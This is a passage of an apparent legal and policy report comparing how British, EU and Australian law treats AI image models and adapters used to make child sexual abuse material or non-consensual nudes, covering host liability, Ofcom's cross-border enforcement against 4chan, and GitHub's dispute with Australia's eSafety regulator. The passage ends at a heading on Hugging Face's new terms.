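A general base model can often produce illegal images, but section 46A covers a model only if somebody made or adapted it for that use. The government promises in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and says it targets offenders who optimise models for CSAM. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains no exemption for developers and does not mention optimisation, so developers' protection depends on the words "for use for creating". A court would probably read those words as referring to the purpose of whoever made or adapted the model. If so, someone who downloads an ordinary base model planning to make CSAM does not break section 46A by having it, although he commits a different offence when he makes the first image.

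It is less certain how 66I applies to a base model, because the test in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* depends on what a reasonable person would think "having regard to all the circumstances". A developer who advertises a model for undressing people will clearly fail this test, while one who publishes a general model that happens to draw nudes well probably will not. That could change if the model's main use became notorious and the developer kept promoting the model.

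Hanson and Levitt add that the offence applies whether or not the people in the pictures consent, whereas the European Union's ban concerns systems that make sexual images without consent. A British company that makes fake nudes of its own willing performers therefore needs the "all reasonable steps" defence. A company that runs its model on its own servers can check who is in each photograph, refuse requests and close accounts. The developer of a downloadable model has to take all its precautions before publication, for instance by leaving certain pictures out of the training data. The Act does not specify whether such precautions could ever amount to "all reasonable steps" for a model the developer can no longer control.

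An adapter trained on abuse images is the clearest case under section 46A. It works only with a base model, but the offence covers anything that facilitates the creation of such images. The trainer commits the offence by making the adapter, the seller by supplying it and the buyer by possessing it. Someone who receives it without asking for it has a defence if they do not keep it for an unreasonable time, but they must prove this, as must anyone who relies on the other defences.

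The Act also allows for testing, a difficulty for any shared list of illegal models. People who handle such a model to prevent or investigate crime have a defence, as do Ofcom and the intelligence agencies. A minister may also permit other organisations to possess these models to examine what the models do. Britain could use this power to create a body that may lawfully judge a suspected file, although hosts abroad would not have to accept its verdict.

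The Act also lets a border officer require a traveller to unlock his phone or laptop if the officer reasonably suspects that he is carrying CSAM. A scan of about 15 seconds then compares the device's contents with a police database of known material. A newly trained adapter would not be in the database, so it would not trigger an alert. If the traveller refuses without reasonable cause, officers can seize the device and examine all of it, which would give them a better chance of finding a model.

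The adapter of a British actress's face, from the earlier example, is much harder to classify. Under 66I, the tool must be for making pictures that appear to be photographs or film of an adult in what Kangs Solicitors call "an intimate state". An adapter trained only on her face could be used to make a parody poster as well as pornography, so the circumstances of the upload would matter more than the file. If the page shows her fully clothed and contains no reference to sex, the uploader is probably safe. Nude sample pictures, or advice to combine the adapter with a pornographic model, would count heavily against the uploader. A host that compares only the hashes of uploads could not tell a lawful upload from a criminal one of the same file.

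### A host that has received a complaint

Suppose the actress finds the adapter and writes to the website that hosts it. Both offences contain a safe harbour for any "internet service provider", which the Act defines broadly enough to include a model host. A provider that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it, and promptly removes the file or disables access once it knows. These sections do not require it to look for such files.

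People are likely to argue over what counts as knowing. A message that identifies the page and points to its nude sample pictures should be enough, but a bare complaint that an adapter resembles someone may not be. The Act also sets no time limit for "promptly". Elsewhere it gives platforms 48 hours to take down intimate images, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), but that deadline applies to the images rather than the models used to make them.

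A host that ignores the complaint loses the safe harbour, but prosecutors would still have to prove the offence. Under 66I they would argue that a reasonable person who knew about the complaint and the sample pictures would consider that the host was now supplying a generator of fake intimate images. If they succeeded, directors and managers who had consented to the offence would also be liable.

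The safe harbour protects only the storage of a user's file, but many hosts also run models for their visitors. A website that loads the adapter and generates the image on its own computers is doing more than storing information, and the definition of a "thing" includes a service. Such a host might need the defence that it took all reasonable steps, even if no one has complained yet.

### British nationals and companies abroad

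Section 72 of the 2003 Act extends the new offences beyond Britain. A British national who does something abroad that would break section 46A or 66I in England and Wales commits the offence, whatever the local law says. The new sections apply the same rule to companies and associations formed under the law of any part of the United Kingdom. The 2003 Act also covers foreigners who live in Britain, but only if the act is a crime where they did it.

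The law therefore covers a British citizen who sells nudification adapters from Spain and a London company that keeps its servers in Asia. It does not cover the Spaniard who trained the actress's adapter or an American host. A prosecutor could argue that a foreign website supplies a file in England whenever somebody there downloads it. The argument might work against a site that courted British customers, but the new sections do not settle the point.

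Parliament could probably have covered the foreign uploader too, because the harm was to a woman in Britain. But to have him extradited from Spain or the United States, British police would still have needed his conduct to be a crime there as well.

### Sites that changed and sites that left

Ofcom can act without a crime or an arrest. Burges Salmon's *4chan challenges Ofcom's jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act* reports Ofcom's position that the Act binds any service that has British users or targets the British market, wherever the company is. Services must assess the risk of illegal content and remove such content quickly when they learn of it, and pornography sites must check visitors' ages. Ofcom can fine a provider up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The Act appears to cover websites where people upload models for others to download, and the model host Civitai withdrew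 from Britain in 2025 rather than meet the Act's requirements.

The first duties took effect in March 2025. By October that year Ofcom had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps, according to its *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025). Some cases concerned file-sharing services that offenders used to distribute CSAM. Two of these services, 1Fichier and Gofile, agreed to install perceptual hash-matching. Four others responded by geoblocking Britain, and Ofcom closed its investigations into them.

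These results differ greatly for people outside Britain. Hash-matching removes known abuse images for a site's users in every country, so the British rule improved the service worldwide, much as the French order had changed Yahoo's auctions for Americans. The four sites that left Britain did not have to change anything for their other visitors. For Ofcom, both groups had stopped breaking the law, because its duties concern people in the United Kingdom.

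In November 2025 Ofcom also fined Itai Tech, the provider of a nudification site, £50,000 for failing to check visitors' ages and £5,000 for failing to answer a request for information. A nudification site could comply with the age-check rule by confirming that its customers were adults, and still sell them fake nudes of other people. Section 66I deals with the product itself, but it may not reach a foreign provider.

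### What a geoblock does

A website that geoblocks Britain looks up each visitor's internet address in a database that assigns ranges of addresses to countries, and refuses to serve the page if the address is listed as British. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around this by routing the connection through a computer in another country, so that the website receives that computer's address instead.

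Ofcom accepts geoblocks because it believes they significantly reduce the chance of people in Britain encountering illegal or harmful content. That is plausible for anyone who follows a link out of curiosity, and for many children. A block's effect depends partly on how seriously the site's operator takes it. An online suicide forum, the subject of Ofcom's first investigation under the Act, blocked British IP addresses but showed British visitors a message promoting ways around the block. The forum removed the message after Ofcom intervened, and Ofcom kept the case open to monitor whether the block kept working.

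A geoblock offers weaker protection against a model file than against a forum or a nudification site. Users of a blocked website have to get past the geoblock on every visit, but someone who wants an adapter has to do so only once, or get a copy from someone who already has, and can then run the file at home indefinitely. A geoblock probably still deters beginners who would otherwise have found the adapter by browsing a catalogue, and keeps them from the newer adapters that appear with each new base model.

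If a host blocks Britain but leaves the actress's adapter online, the block does almost nothing for her, because users in other countries can still make fake nudes of her and post them on sites that people in Britain can open. She would be much better off if the host removed the adapter and kept serving Britain. The block also cuts off British artists and researchers who used the host for lawful models.

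### Fines that stay unpaid

In October 2026 Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Two providers had paid fines totalling £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the amount imposed.

The explanation is mostly geographical. If a company has property in Britain, Ofcom can get a judgment from a British court and send bailiffs. If it doesn't, Ofcom has to find assets and people abroad, often with help from foreign police or private investigators, and the local courts may not recognise a British judgment. Griffiths writes that some providers have deliberately structured themselves to avoid enforcement, for example by incorporating where the company register reveals little. He expects larger firms to be more likely to pay.

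However, unpaid fines are a poor measure of whether the sites changed. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and also announced that the provider had introduced the checks. But the political blog Guido Fawkes, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), reported from a parliamentary hearing in October that four of the offending sites had geoblocked Britain and three were carrying on exactly as before.

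The present rules also give a foreign site little reason to comply early. Ofcom may not ask a court to block a site just because it owes a fine. A site with no British assets can therefore ignore Ofcom until it is caught, then introduce age checks or block British visitors, and leave the fine unpaid. It loses almost nothing by waiting unless Ofcom can trace its money.

Large companies have more to lose in Britain. After users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, made sexualised fakes of real people, techUK's *Grok nudification and addressing online harms to women and girls* criticised Ofcom's guidance on protecting women for being only advisory. Yet Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, later gave X as an example of a company that had changed. His evidence, in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026), also describes Meta as engaging with the regulator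 despite having sued it three times.

### 4chan against Ofcom

4chan, whose posts Kilcher used to train GPT-4chan, has taken the opposite course. The company behind it is incorporated in Delaware and has no staff, offices or equipment in Britain. Ofcom asked it for its assessment of the risks from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue, and received neither. In October 2025 it fined the company £20,000, with a daily penalty that eventually added £6,000. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, breaks down the larger penalties that followed in March 2026:

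- £450,000 for having no age checks to keep children from pornography
- £50,000 for failings over the risk assessment
- £20,000 for failings in its terms of service

4chan has refused to pay. When Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000, the site's American lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

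The site's owner and the company behind Kiwi Farms, another American forum, had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025. Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void and will make excellent hamster* sets out their arguments. Ofcom had sent its orders by email, but they argued it should have used the treaty under which Britain and the United States assist each other in legal matters. They also argued that the Online Safety Act violated their constitutional rights, including freedom of speech, and that they were shielded by Section 230, an American law protecting platforms from liability for what users post. They asked the court to forbid Ofcom to enforce the Act against them in the United States.

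Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 without deciding any of this. American law generally gives foreign governments and their agencies immunity from civil suits. He found that the exception for commercial activity did not apply because Ofcom had been regulating, which private businesses do not do. Curcio reports that he wrote that the forums were using American courts as "a sword against Ofcom" when they should have used them only as a shield.

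4chan may still have that protection if Ofcom tries to collect the penalties. Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to enforce them, and Contreras observed that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and need not enforce those that punish rather than compensate. Later judges are not bound by these remarks, but Ofcom can take little encouragement from them. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026) treats them as settling the matter in practice. He also quotes Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, who told MPs that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point when "we won't be able to recover that money".

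Byrne is an advocate for his client, and one of his own figures suggests that 4chan is unusual. He says that about 200 American platforms received orders from Ofcom and only four refused, all of them his clients. A model host with British customers, investors or staff would give up much more than 4chan by refusing. For a host with none of these, 4chan's experience suggests that a British fine carries little financial risk if the host keeps its assets out of Britain.

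### American bills against foreign orders

Some members of Congress want to remove the immunity that protected Ofcom. Two bills were before Congress in October 2026: the GRANITE Act, which has House and Senate versions, and the HOMEFRONT Act in the House. Byrne, who campaigns for the GRANITE Act, says either bill would let Americans who receive orders from what he calls foreign censors sue the agencies responsible in federal court. He describes Britain, Australia and Russia as threats of the same kind.

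If such a law had existed in 2025, Contreras could not have dismissed 4chan's suit on the ground he chose. He would have had to consider the constitutional arguments, and could have awarded damages or issued an order against Ofcom. Like a British fine on 4chan, an American judgment against Ofcom would be hard to collect, unless the agency had property in the United States. But a regulator might hesitate to write to an American company at all if each letter could lead to a lawsuit.

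That would matter for AI models because so many hosts are American. Ofcom can now send a Californian host a formal demand without legal risk in the United States, and most companies appear to take its letters seriously. If the bills passed and covered such demands, Ofcom might prefer informal requests, or measures it can carry out entirely in Britain.

### Blocking by court order

The strongest of those measures are the Online Safety Act's "business disruption measures". Ofcom can ask a British court to order other companies to cut off a site's British income or block access to the site from Britain. Goldsmith described this kind of action against local intermediaries. British internet providers have to obey British courts, so no American judge needs to be involved. Even Byrne concedes that Britain has a sovereign right to block 4chan, and he says his client has already accepted this as a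 worthwhile sacrifice.

Griffiths's letter to the Lords mainly lists reasons why the power is hard to use, and he reports no order that Ofcom has obtained. Ofcom has to show that a site is still breaching its duties, so a site can end the case by geoblocking Britain or going offline, and then return. An urgent interim order requires almost as much evidence as a full one. It is also unclear when an order can be extended to mirrors of a blocked site without a new hearing.

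He suggests letting courts block sites that have stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again, and sites that have not paid their fines. He also wants a lower threshold for urgent cases and explicit permission for "dynamic" orders, which Ofcom could extend to new copies of the same site. For the most serious emergencies, he raises the possibility of letting Ofcom demand temporary action from a service without first going to court. Byrne objects that Parliament has already rejected powers to block foreign sites before an investigation, and that anyone with a VPN could get around the blocks.

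Dynamic orders would help most against nudification sites, which can move to a new address but must stay easy for customers to find. They would be poorly suited to blocking a single adapter, because an internet provider can block a website but normally can't see which file a customer is downloading over an encrypted connection. A court that wanted to keep one adapter out of Britain would probably have to block the whole host, including every lawful model on it.

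## The European Union's ban on systems that make sexual images without consent

The European Union bans nudification tools from the market as unsafe products, whereas Britain made supplying them a crime. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced the ban by amending the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The ban has applied in all 27 member states since 2 December 2026 and binds foreign companies that supply the Union. Its wording suits websites and apps better than downloadable models, which may not count as the "AI systems" that the Act bans.

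### Why the Union added the ban

Article 5 of the AI Act lists forbidden practices, such as rating people by their social behaviour. In early 2026 Spain proposed adding sexual deepfakes, while governments were negotiating a package to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records that Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the idea. Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law. Finland opposed any new prohibition that might delay the package. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament approved the result in June by 423 votes to 57.

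Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's work on the package with Arba Kokalari, argued that victims previously had to seek a remedy after finding an image of themselves, whereas the ban would stop such images "at source" (quoted in Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). This is a good argument for acting against websites, since one site can make fakes of thousands of people who will never learn who was responsible. It is a weaker argument for acting against downloadable models, because each copy is a separate source.

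### Which images the ban covers

Point (ba) covers systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The person doesn't have to live in the Union, so the ban also protects the British actress in the earlier example. Point (bb) covers systems that make CSAM, including entirely synthetic material.

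The European Parliament and Council explain the ban's limits in recital 12, an introductory paragraph that guides courts but creates no duties. A picture counts as realistic if the person's face, voice or body looks or sounds credible, even in an absurd setting. The ban does not cover cartoons or partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts. Point (ba) therefore does not ban a system that makes pictures of a colleague in a bikini, unless it also shows her in a sexual act. Paragraph 1b excludes software that only brightens an existing nude photograph or changes its background.

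Point (bb) makes an exception for people who have a defence under national law. Recital 13 gives the example of testers who check whether a system complies with the ban, so a member state could let a body test suspected models, as Britain can.

### Two ways for a provider to break the law

Under the AI Act, a provider is someone who develops a system and supplies it under their own name. Paragraph 1a forbids providers from supplying a system in two situations.

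The first depends on the system's intended purpose. A provider may not supply a system meant to make CSAM, or sexual images of people without their consent. Under recital 12, a system built to make nudes of real people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture. Nudification sites will presumably answer that they intend their customers to have consent, but a box ticked by the customer does not prove that the person in the picture consented.

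The second situation concerns systems with other purposes, such as general image generators. An authority would have to show all of the following:

1. Forbidden images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training or capabilities.
2. Users can get that result "without requiring significant technical modification".
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

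One freak picture would not be enough, because the result has to be reproducible. Recital 12 treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. It gives examples, but several work only while the provider runs the model:

| Safeguard | On the provider's own servers | In a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | Works | Stays in the file, though later fine-tuning may undo it |
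| Training the model to refuse | Works | Stays in the file, though later fine-tuning may undo it |
| Filters on requests and finished pictures | Work | Work only if the user keeps them |
| Usage restrictions | The provider can close an account | The user has to obey the licence |
| Detecting abuse | The provider can see requests | The provider sees nothing |

*How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) describes the ban as aimed at users as well as developers, but it covers only some users. Paragraph 1a forbids a "deployer" to use any system for the purpose of making these images, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. A photo studio that uses an image model to undress its clients breaks Article 5, but a private individual who does the same to a neighbour probably does not.

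Someone who makes a sexual deepfake without consent may still commit a crime under national law. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing such images. It does not require them to punish people who make the images but keep them private, although Britain now does.

### Open-source releases

The AI Act generally exempts systems released under free and open-source licences. Article 2(12) withdraws this exemption from any system that falls under Article 5, so releasing a nudification tool under such a licence does not exempt it from the ban.

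How a developer releases a system can still affect what it has to do later. If people get around the safeguards, recital 12 calls for corrective measures that are reasonable given the system's "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A company that runs its own model might have to repair a filter within days, while a developer who has published the weights might only have to replace the faulty version on its page.

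This allowance applies only to correction after release. Developers must still take reasonable precautions beforehand, and recital 12 requires those precautions to account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. A regulator could reasonably expect more testing before an open release, because the developer can do little afterwards.

### Whether a file of weights is an AI system

According to recital 97 of the AI Act, models are essential parts of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". To become systems, they need other components, such as a user interface. Since Article 5 forbids only systems, someone who uploads only a model's weights could argue that they have not supplied anything the article covers. The argument is even stronger for an adapter, which cannot run without a base model.

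This reading would leave a large gap. Anyone can turn weights into a working system by opening them in free software, so a regulator might call the missing interface a formality. The legislators also mentioned open-source releases in recital 12, which suggests they were thinking of published models. However, some open-source releases include an interface, so they may have meant only those. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the legislators could have added models to Article 5.

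Two months before the ban took effect, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommended in *Targeted and Ignored* that it also cover the misuse of open-weight models, so they evidently did not assume that it would. There is little doubt about this in Britain, because the new offences there cover files as well as services.

The European Commission may answer this question soon. It has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Guidelines would help developers and national authorities but would not settle the question. The Commission described its 2025 guidelines on the older prohibitions as non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

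### Adding someone else's adapter

Suppose a base model cannot draw a convincing nude until the user loads an adapter made by a third party. The liability of the base model's developer may depend on whether loading the adapter is a "significant technical modification", a term the regulation does not define.

A court could judge the modification by the user's effort and find it minor, since loading an adapter takes a few clicks and no programming. It could instead judge by the effect, which sounds significant even if the file is small, because the adapter changes the model's calculations and gives it a new ability.

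Under the effort test, the developer of almost any capable downloadable image model would have to rely on its safeguards, and it is hard to see which safeguard could stop every adapter that strangers might train. Under the effect test, liability would usually fall instead on whoever supplied the model and adapter together, such as a nudification site that loads both on its own server. If someone merges the adapter into the base model and offers the result as a nudification app, its purpose makes it illegal, regardless of how much the model was modified.

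The effect test seems closer to what the legislators wanted. Recital 12 states that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images, and the effort test would make a developer's liability depend on what other people publish later. The drawback of the effect test is that a developer could release a model knowing that suitable adapters will appear within days.

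### Anonymous uploaders and the Union market

A provider "places on the market" a system by supplying it in the Union for the first time, for payment or free of charge, in the course of a commercial activity. The provider's location does not matter. It is less clear how the ban applies to a file that a developer first published before December 2026 and that Europeans still download.

An anonymous user outside the Union who uploads a complete nudification app to an American host is probably its provider, because he made it and published it under his username. An authority would still have to show that he acted commercially. Selling the app or collecting a bounty for it should be enough, but giving it away as a hobby may not be. The authority would also have to connect the upload to the Union market. Under European product law, that depends on whether the online offer targets customers in the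 Union, and a page in English that anyone can open is weak evidence that it does. Even if the authority proved both points, it would still have to find the anonymous user.

The Spaniard who trained the actress's adapter would be easier to find. His case depends on whether an adapter is an AI system and whether his hobby is a commercial activity, and he could reasonably argue that neither is true.

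The host is normally not the provider, since it did not develop the app or put its name on it. That changes if the host runs a model for its visitors, because it then offers them a working system from its own computers.

### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A nudification company with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000. The Union wrote this rule to protect start-ups, but most operators of nudification sites probably benefit from it too.

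National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that removes dangerous toys and appliances from sale, handle most enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is solely responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for those that form part of a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore oversees Grok on X, while a national authority oversees a small site that builds on someone else's model.

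The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on companies that refuse to cooperate. It can also inspect business premises, but only in the Union. A company with no property in Europe can ignore such orders much as 4chan ignores Ofcom's. If nothing else will remove a serious risk, general product law also lets authorities require internet companies to restrict access to a website.

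### What hosts must do under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the Union's law on online intermediaries, applies to any model host that offers its service to people in the Union. A host based outside the Union must appoint a legal representative in a member state, who can also be held liable if the host does not comply. The AI Act leaves the DSA's safe harbour intact. As in Britain, a host can therefore be liable for a user's file only if it knows the file is illegal and fails to act quickly. Authorities may not impose a general duty to monitor uploads.

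Every host must let people report illegal content electronically. A report counts as giving the host knowledge of the content if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A nude picture of a recognisable actress meets this test more easily than an adapter made to depict her, because lawyers disagree about whether an adapter can break Article 5. The actress would do better to report the sample pictures on the adapter's page, or to rely on a national law that clearly covers the file. If the host removes something, it must also give the uploader its reasons. Regulators may soon have to apply these duties to models, since official complaints followed an audit of Hugging Face by the research group AI Forensics.

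The DSA's strictest duties, to assess and reduce the risks a service creates for society, apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Shultz and colleagues object that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. They searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight had a fake image online at the time, and others appeared only in old search results, so the total of 50 is higher than the number of members who were in actual pictures. But 22 appeared on pages that combined their portrait or biography with a link to a nudification tool. The DSA also sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas Britain and the United States require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours.

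On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the DSA to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. Stanciuc reports that the Commission asked how nudification apps reach users through these services and what the companies had done to limit this. The requests are not findings of wrongdoing, but all three companies have a strong reason to answer because they do a lot of business in Europe.

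### Nudification sites on the first day

That same morning, the publication Indicator checked whether the ten most-visited nudification websites still opened in Germany and Italy, and nine did. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) cites estimates from the analytics company Similarweb that the sites had 6.3 million visits from the Union in October, about a sixth of the worldwide total of more than 38 million.

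The journalists then tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who did not exist:

- none refused the picture because of its content
- eight began to undress it without payment
- six showed a nude result for free

Because the test used a picture of an invented person, it avoided harming a real woman, but it also did not prove a breach of point (ba), which protects only identifiable people. But the sites had no obvious way of knowing that the picture was artificial, and they relied mainly on tick boxes and pop-up warnings about consent, which looks inadequate under recital 12's standard. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process photographs or let testers use real pictures that people have donated for the purpose.

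A check on the first morning of the ban showed that most of the largest sites had not withdrawn from Germany and Italy, although the Union had published the law more than four months earlier. The check was too early to show whether the ban will work, because no authority had had time to investigate. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An authority would naturally target the sites' operators, but if it closed one site, another operator could use the same model.

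### Objections from digital-rights groups

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-society organisations, accepts that the harm is severe but opposed the whole package. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi's joint paper with Amnesty International and others, argues that the ban relies on vague and possibly overbroad concepts of intimacy and sexual content. The groups fear it could harm sex workers, sexual-health information, security research and tools with both lawful and unlawful uses. They also insist that developers should not be liable merely because others can adapt or misuse a general system.

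Recital 12 addresses part of this by protecting consensual images, medical uses and non-realistic art. The groups also complain that the ban focuses on body parts and identifiable people instead of consent, which seems inconsistent with a text that makes explicit consent decisive. Their warning about excessive filtering is more convincing, because a company risks a large fine if it fails to block a forbidden image but only a customer's annoyance if it refuses a lawful nude.

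EDRi also objects to how the legislators introduced the ban. Article 112 of the AI Act already provides for a regular review of the prohibited practices, with time to consult the people affected, and the groups wanted the Union to use that review. Finland had also wanted to keep new prohibitions out of the package, but out of concern that they would delay it. Victims would probably have waited longer for a ban under the ordinary review.

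The groups' last objection is that companies may still develop a banned system in the Union and sell it elsewhere, because Article 5 forbids only supplying or using one within the Union. A Spanish company could apparently sell a nudification model only to customers in Brazil without breaking the ban, though Spanish criminal law might still apply. A British company that did the same would commit an offence. If the model is a downloadable file, it could also return to the Union, because a Brazilian customer can upload it to a site that Europeans use.

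## Australia's rules for model hosts

Australia regulates the website that offers a model's weights for download. This largely avoids a problem with the European Union's ban, which applies to AI systems and so may not cover a file of weights alone. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, issues binding standards. One of them, dated 2024, is *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard*. It took effect on 22 December that year and has a separate category for model hosts, which it calls "model distribution platforms".

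Industry associations first submitted a draft code for websites, apps and file storage, but eSafety refused to register it in May 2023 because it considered the safeguards inadequate, according to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024). The regulator then wrote the standard itself.

### Which websites the standard covers

A website is a model distribution platform if one of its purposes is to make machine learning models available and it allows users to upload them. The platform may be based anywhere, but the standard applies "only so far as it is provided to end-users in Australia". The standard does not define "machine learning model". An adapter probably counts because it consists of trained weights, though an uploader could object that it does nothing without a base model.

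A host's main duties concern pro-terror material, such as text that urges or teaches terrorist acts, and child sexual exploitation material, which includes CSAM and some other offensive depictions of children. The standard covers text as well as pictures, so it also matters for hosts of language models. The standard does not help the British actress in the earlier example. eSafety's *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026), a briefing for a Senate hearing, acknowledges that the regulator cannot use these rules against the systemic abuse of adults' images.

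Many hosts also run models for their visitors. In Britain and the European Union, this increases a host's legal risk because it is then supplying a working service. In Australia, the host remains a model distribution platform and avoids the stricter duties of other high-risk AI generators, which must, for example, prevent forbidden output and regularly test their models. Two websites could therefore run the same model on their own servers and have different duties, depending on whether users can upload models.

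### What a host must do

| Subject | Section | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 | Require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that each model produces child exploitation or pro-terror material, and enforce this when the host learns of a breach |
| Known misuse | 15 | Take appropriate action, such as limiting access to a model, after learning that the account holder or a user in Australia has used it to make such material |
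| Deterrence | 22 | Have systems that effectively deter and disrupt attempts to use the site for such material |
| Complaints | 27 and 28 | Let people in Australia report material, reply promptly, investigate and tell them the outcome |
| Reporting | 36 | If eSafety asks, report how many models broke the terms, how the host found them and what it did |

People can complain to a host about what its models produce as well as what is on its site. An Australian who finds a picture that somebody made at home with a downloaded model can report it to the host that supplied the model.

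Section 15 differs from the British and European rules because it depends on what people have done with a model, whatever its maker intended. Somebody will eventually misuse almost any popular image model, so the section could pressure hosts to restrict all of them. The word "appropriate" limits the duty. Under section 11, the host's response should be proportionate to the risk to Australians, given the scale and reach of the service. Removing an adapter that people use mainly to make CSAM would clearly be proportionate. A host might argue that a lesser measure is enough for a general base model, and the standard does not settle whether that argument is correct.

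eSafety argued when it made the standard that the rules do not limit lawful expression, because Australian law already forbids the material. That is true of the pictures. But a host that removes a base model also takes away a tool that other people were using lawfully.

The maximum penalty for each breach is 30,000 penalty units for an individual and five times as much for a corporation, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025). At A$330 per unit, this comes to A$9.9 million and A$49.5 million. A court decides the amount. A host with no assets in Australia could presumably ignore a penalty. eSafety can also issue warnings and smaller fines or seek an injunction. It cannot ban a service, but it can ask the Federal Court to make one unavailable to Australians if the service has broken the rules twice and poses a significant risk to community safety.

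### GitHub's argument with the regulator

GitHub, a Microsoft company, runs a website where programmers store and share code. On 6 May 2025 eSafety told GitHub that it considered the site a model distribution platform. It thought GitHub's terms probably broke section 13, because they did not require uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse. It also asked how GitHub was complying with section 15, citing the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an example. According to emails eSafety has since released, it knew of research indicating that people had used the model to create CSAM and that the model's training data had included some. eSafety wrote that the original might no longer be on GitHub, but that "the same or substantially the same model" was.

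Section 15 could be demanding. If a host must act on copies as well as the file in the complaint, it needs a way to recognise those copies, even altered ones. The standard does not define when two models are substantially the same.

GitHub replied on 24 May that it was not designed to distribute models. It explained that models are typically several gigabytes, while GitHub blocks ordinary files larger than about 100 megabytes. GitHub has a separate feature for larger files, but this also has size limits and few people use it.

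The size limit argument is reasonable for base models but weak for adapters. The adapter that Hu and colleagues made for GPT-3 was 35 megabytes, about a third of GitHub's limit, so a user could upload a file that size without the special feature.

eSafety did not mention adapters in its answer of 5 June and relied on the wording of the definition. Making models available need only be "a" purpose of the service, not a significant or predominant one. GitHub met this condition, in the regulator's view, because it offered a catalogue called GitHub Models. It also met the condition about uploads, because users could split a model into several files or use the feature for large ones. Whether the site was well suited to this was irrelevant.

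eSafety also argued that "models" included supporting code, scripts and documentation, and even code for using a model on another site. This argument is less convincing, because the passages eSafety quoted from its explanatory statement list models separately from "associated content and materials", though they support treating a code-sharing site as a host. On eSafety's reading, a programmer who published a short script for running someone else's image model might have to take steps against misuse of that model.

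GitHub disagreed again in an undated reply, arguing that the catalogue was a separate feature with a small, curated selection of models. It said that users could not upload models to the catalogue, that GitHub did not host the models, and that nobody could turn off the models' content filters. eSafety had in effect combined the purpose of one feature with the upload function of another. Whether that is legitimate depends on whether GitHub is one service or two.

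GitHub also worried that it could not detect misuse, because it did not run the models that users shared. This is a fair objection to section 22, which requires systems that disrupt misuse effectively. It is a weaker objection to section 15, which applies only once a host learns of the misuse, for example from a complaint.

GitHub also argued that it met the definition of a social media service, since programmers can follow one another and post code. That could have put it outside the standard, because eSafety accepts that a social media service cannot also be a designated internet service. eSafety (2026) later released a letter from November 2025 saying it did not consider GitHub an age-restricted social media platform. But the letter concerned a different law, on the minimum age for social media accounts, so it does not settle whether GitHub met the definition of a social media service.

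The released emails do not record how the dispute ended, but they contain the clearest public objection from a company that hosts developers' work. They also show that a site can fall under these rules even if its operator does not consider it a model host.

### Hugging Face's new terms
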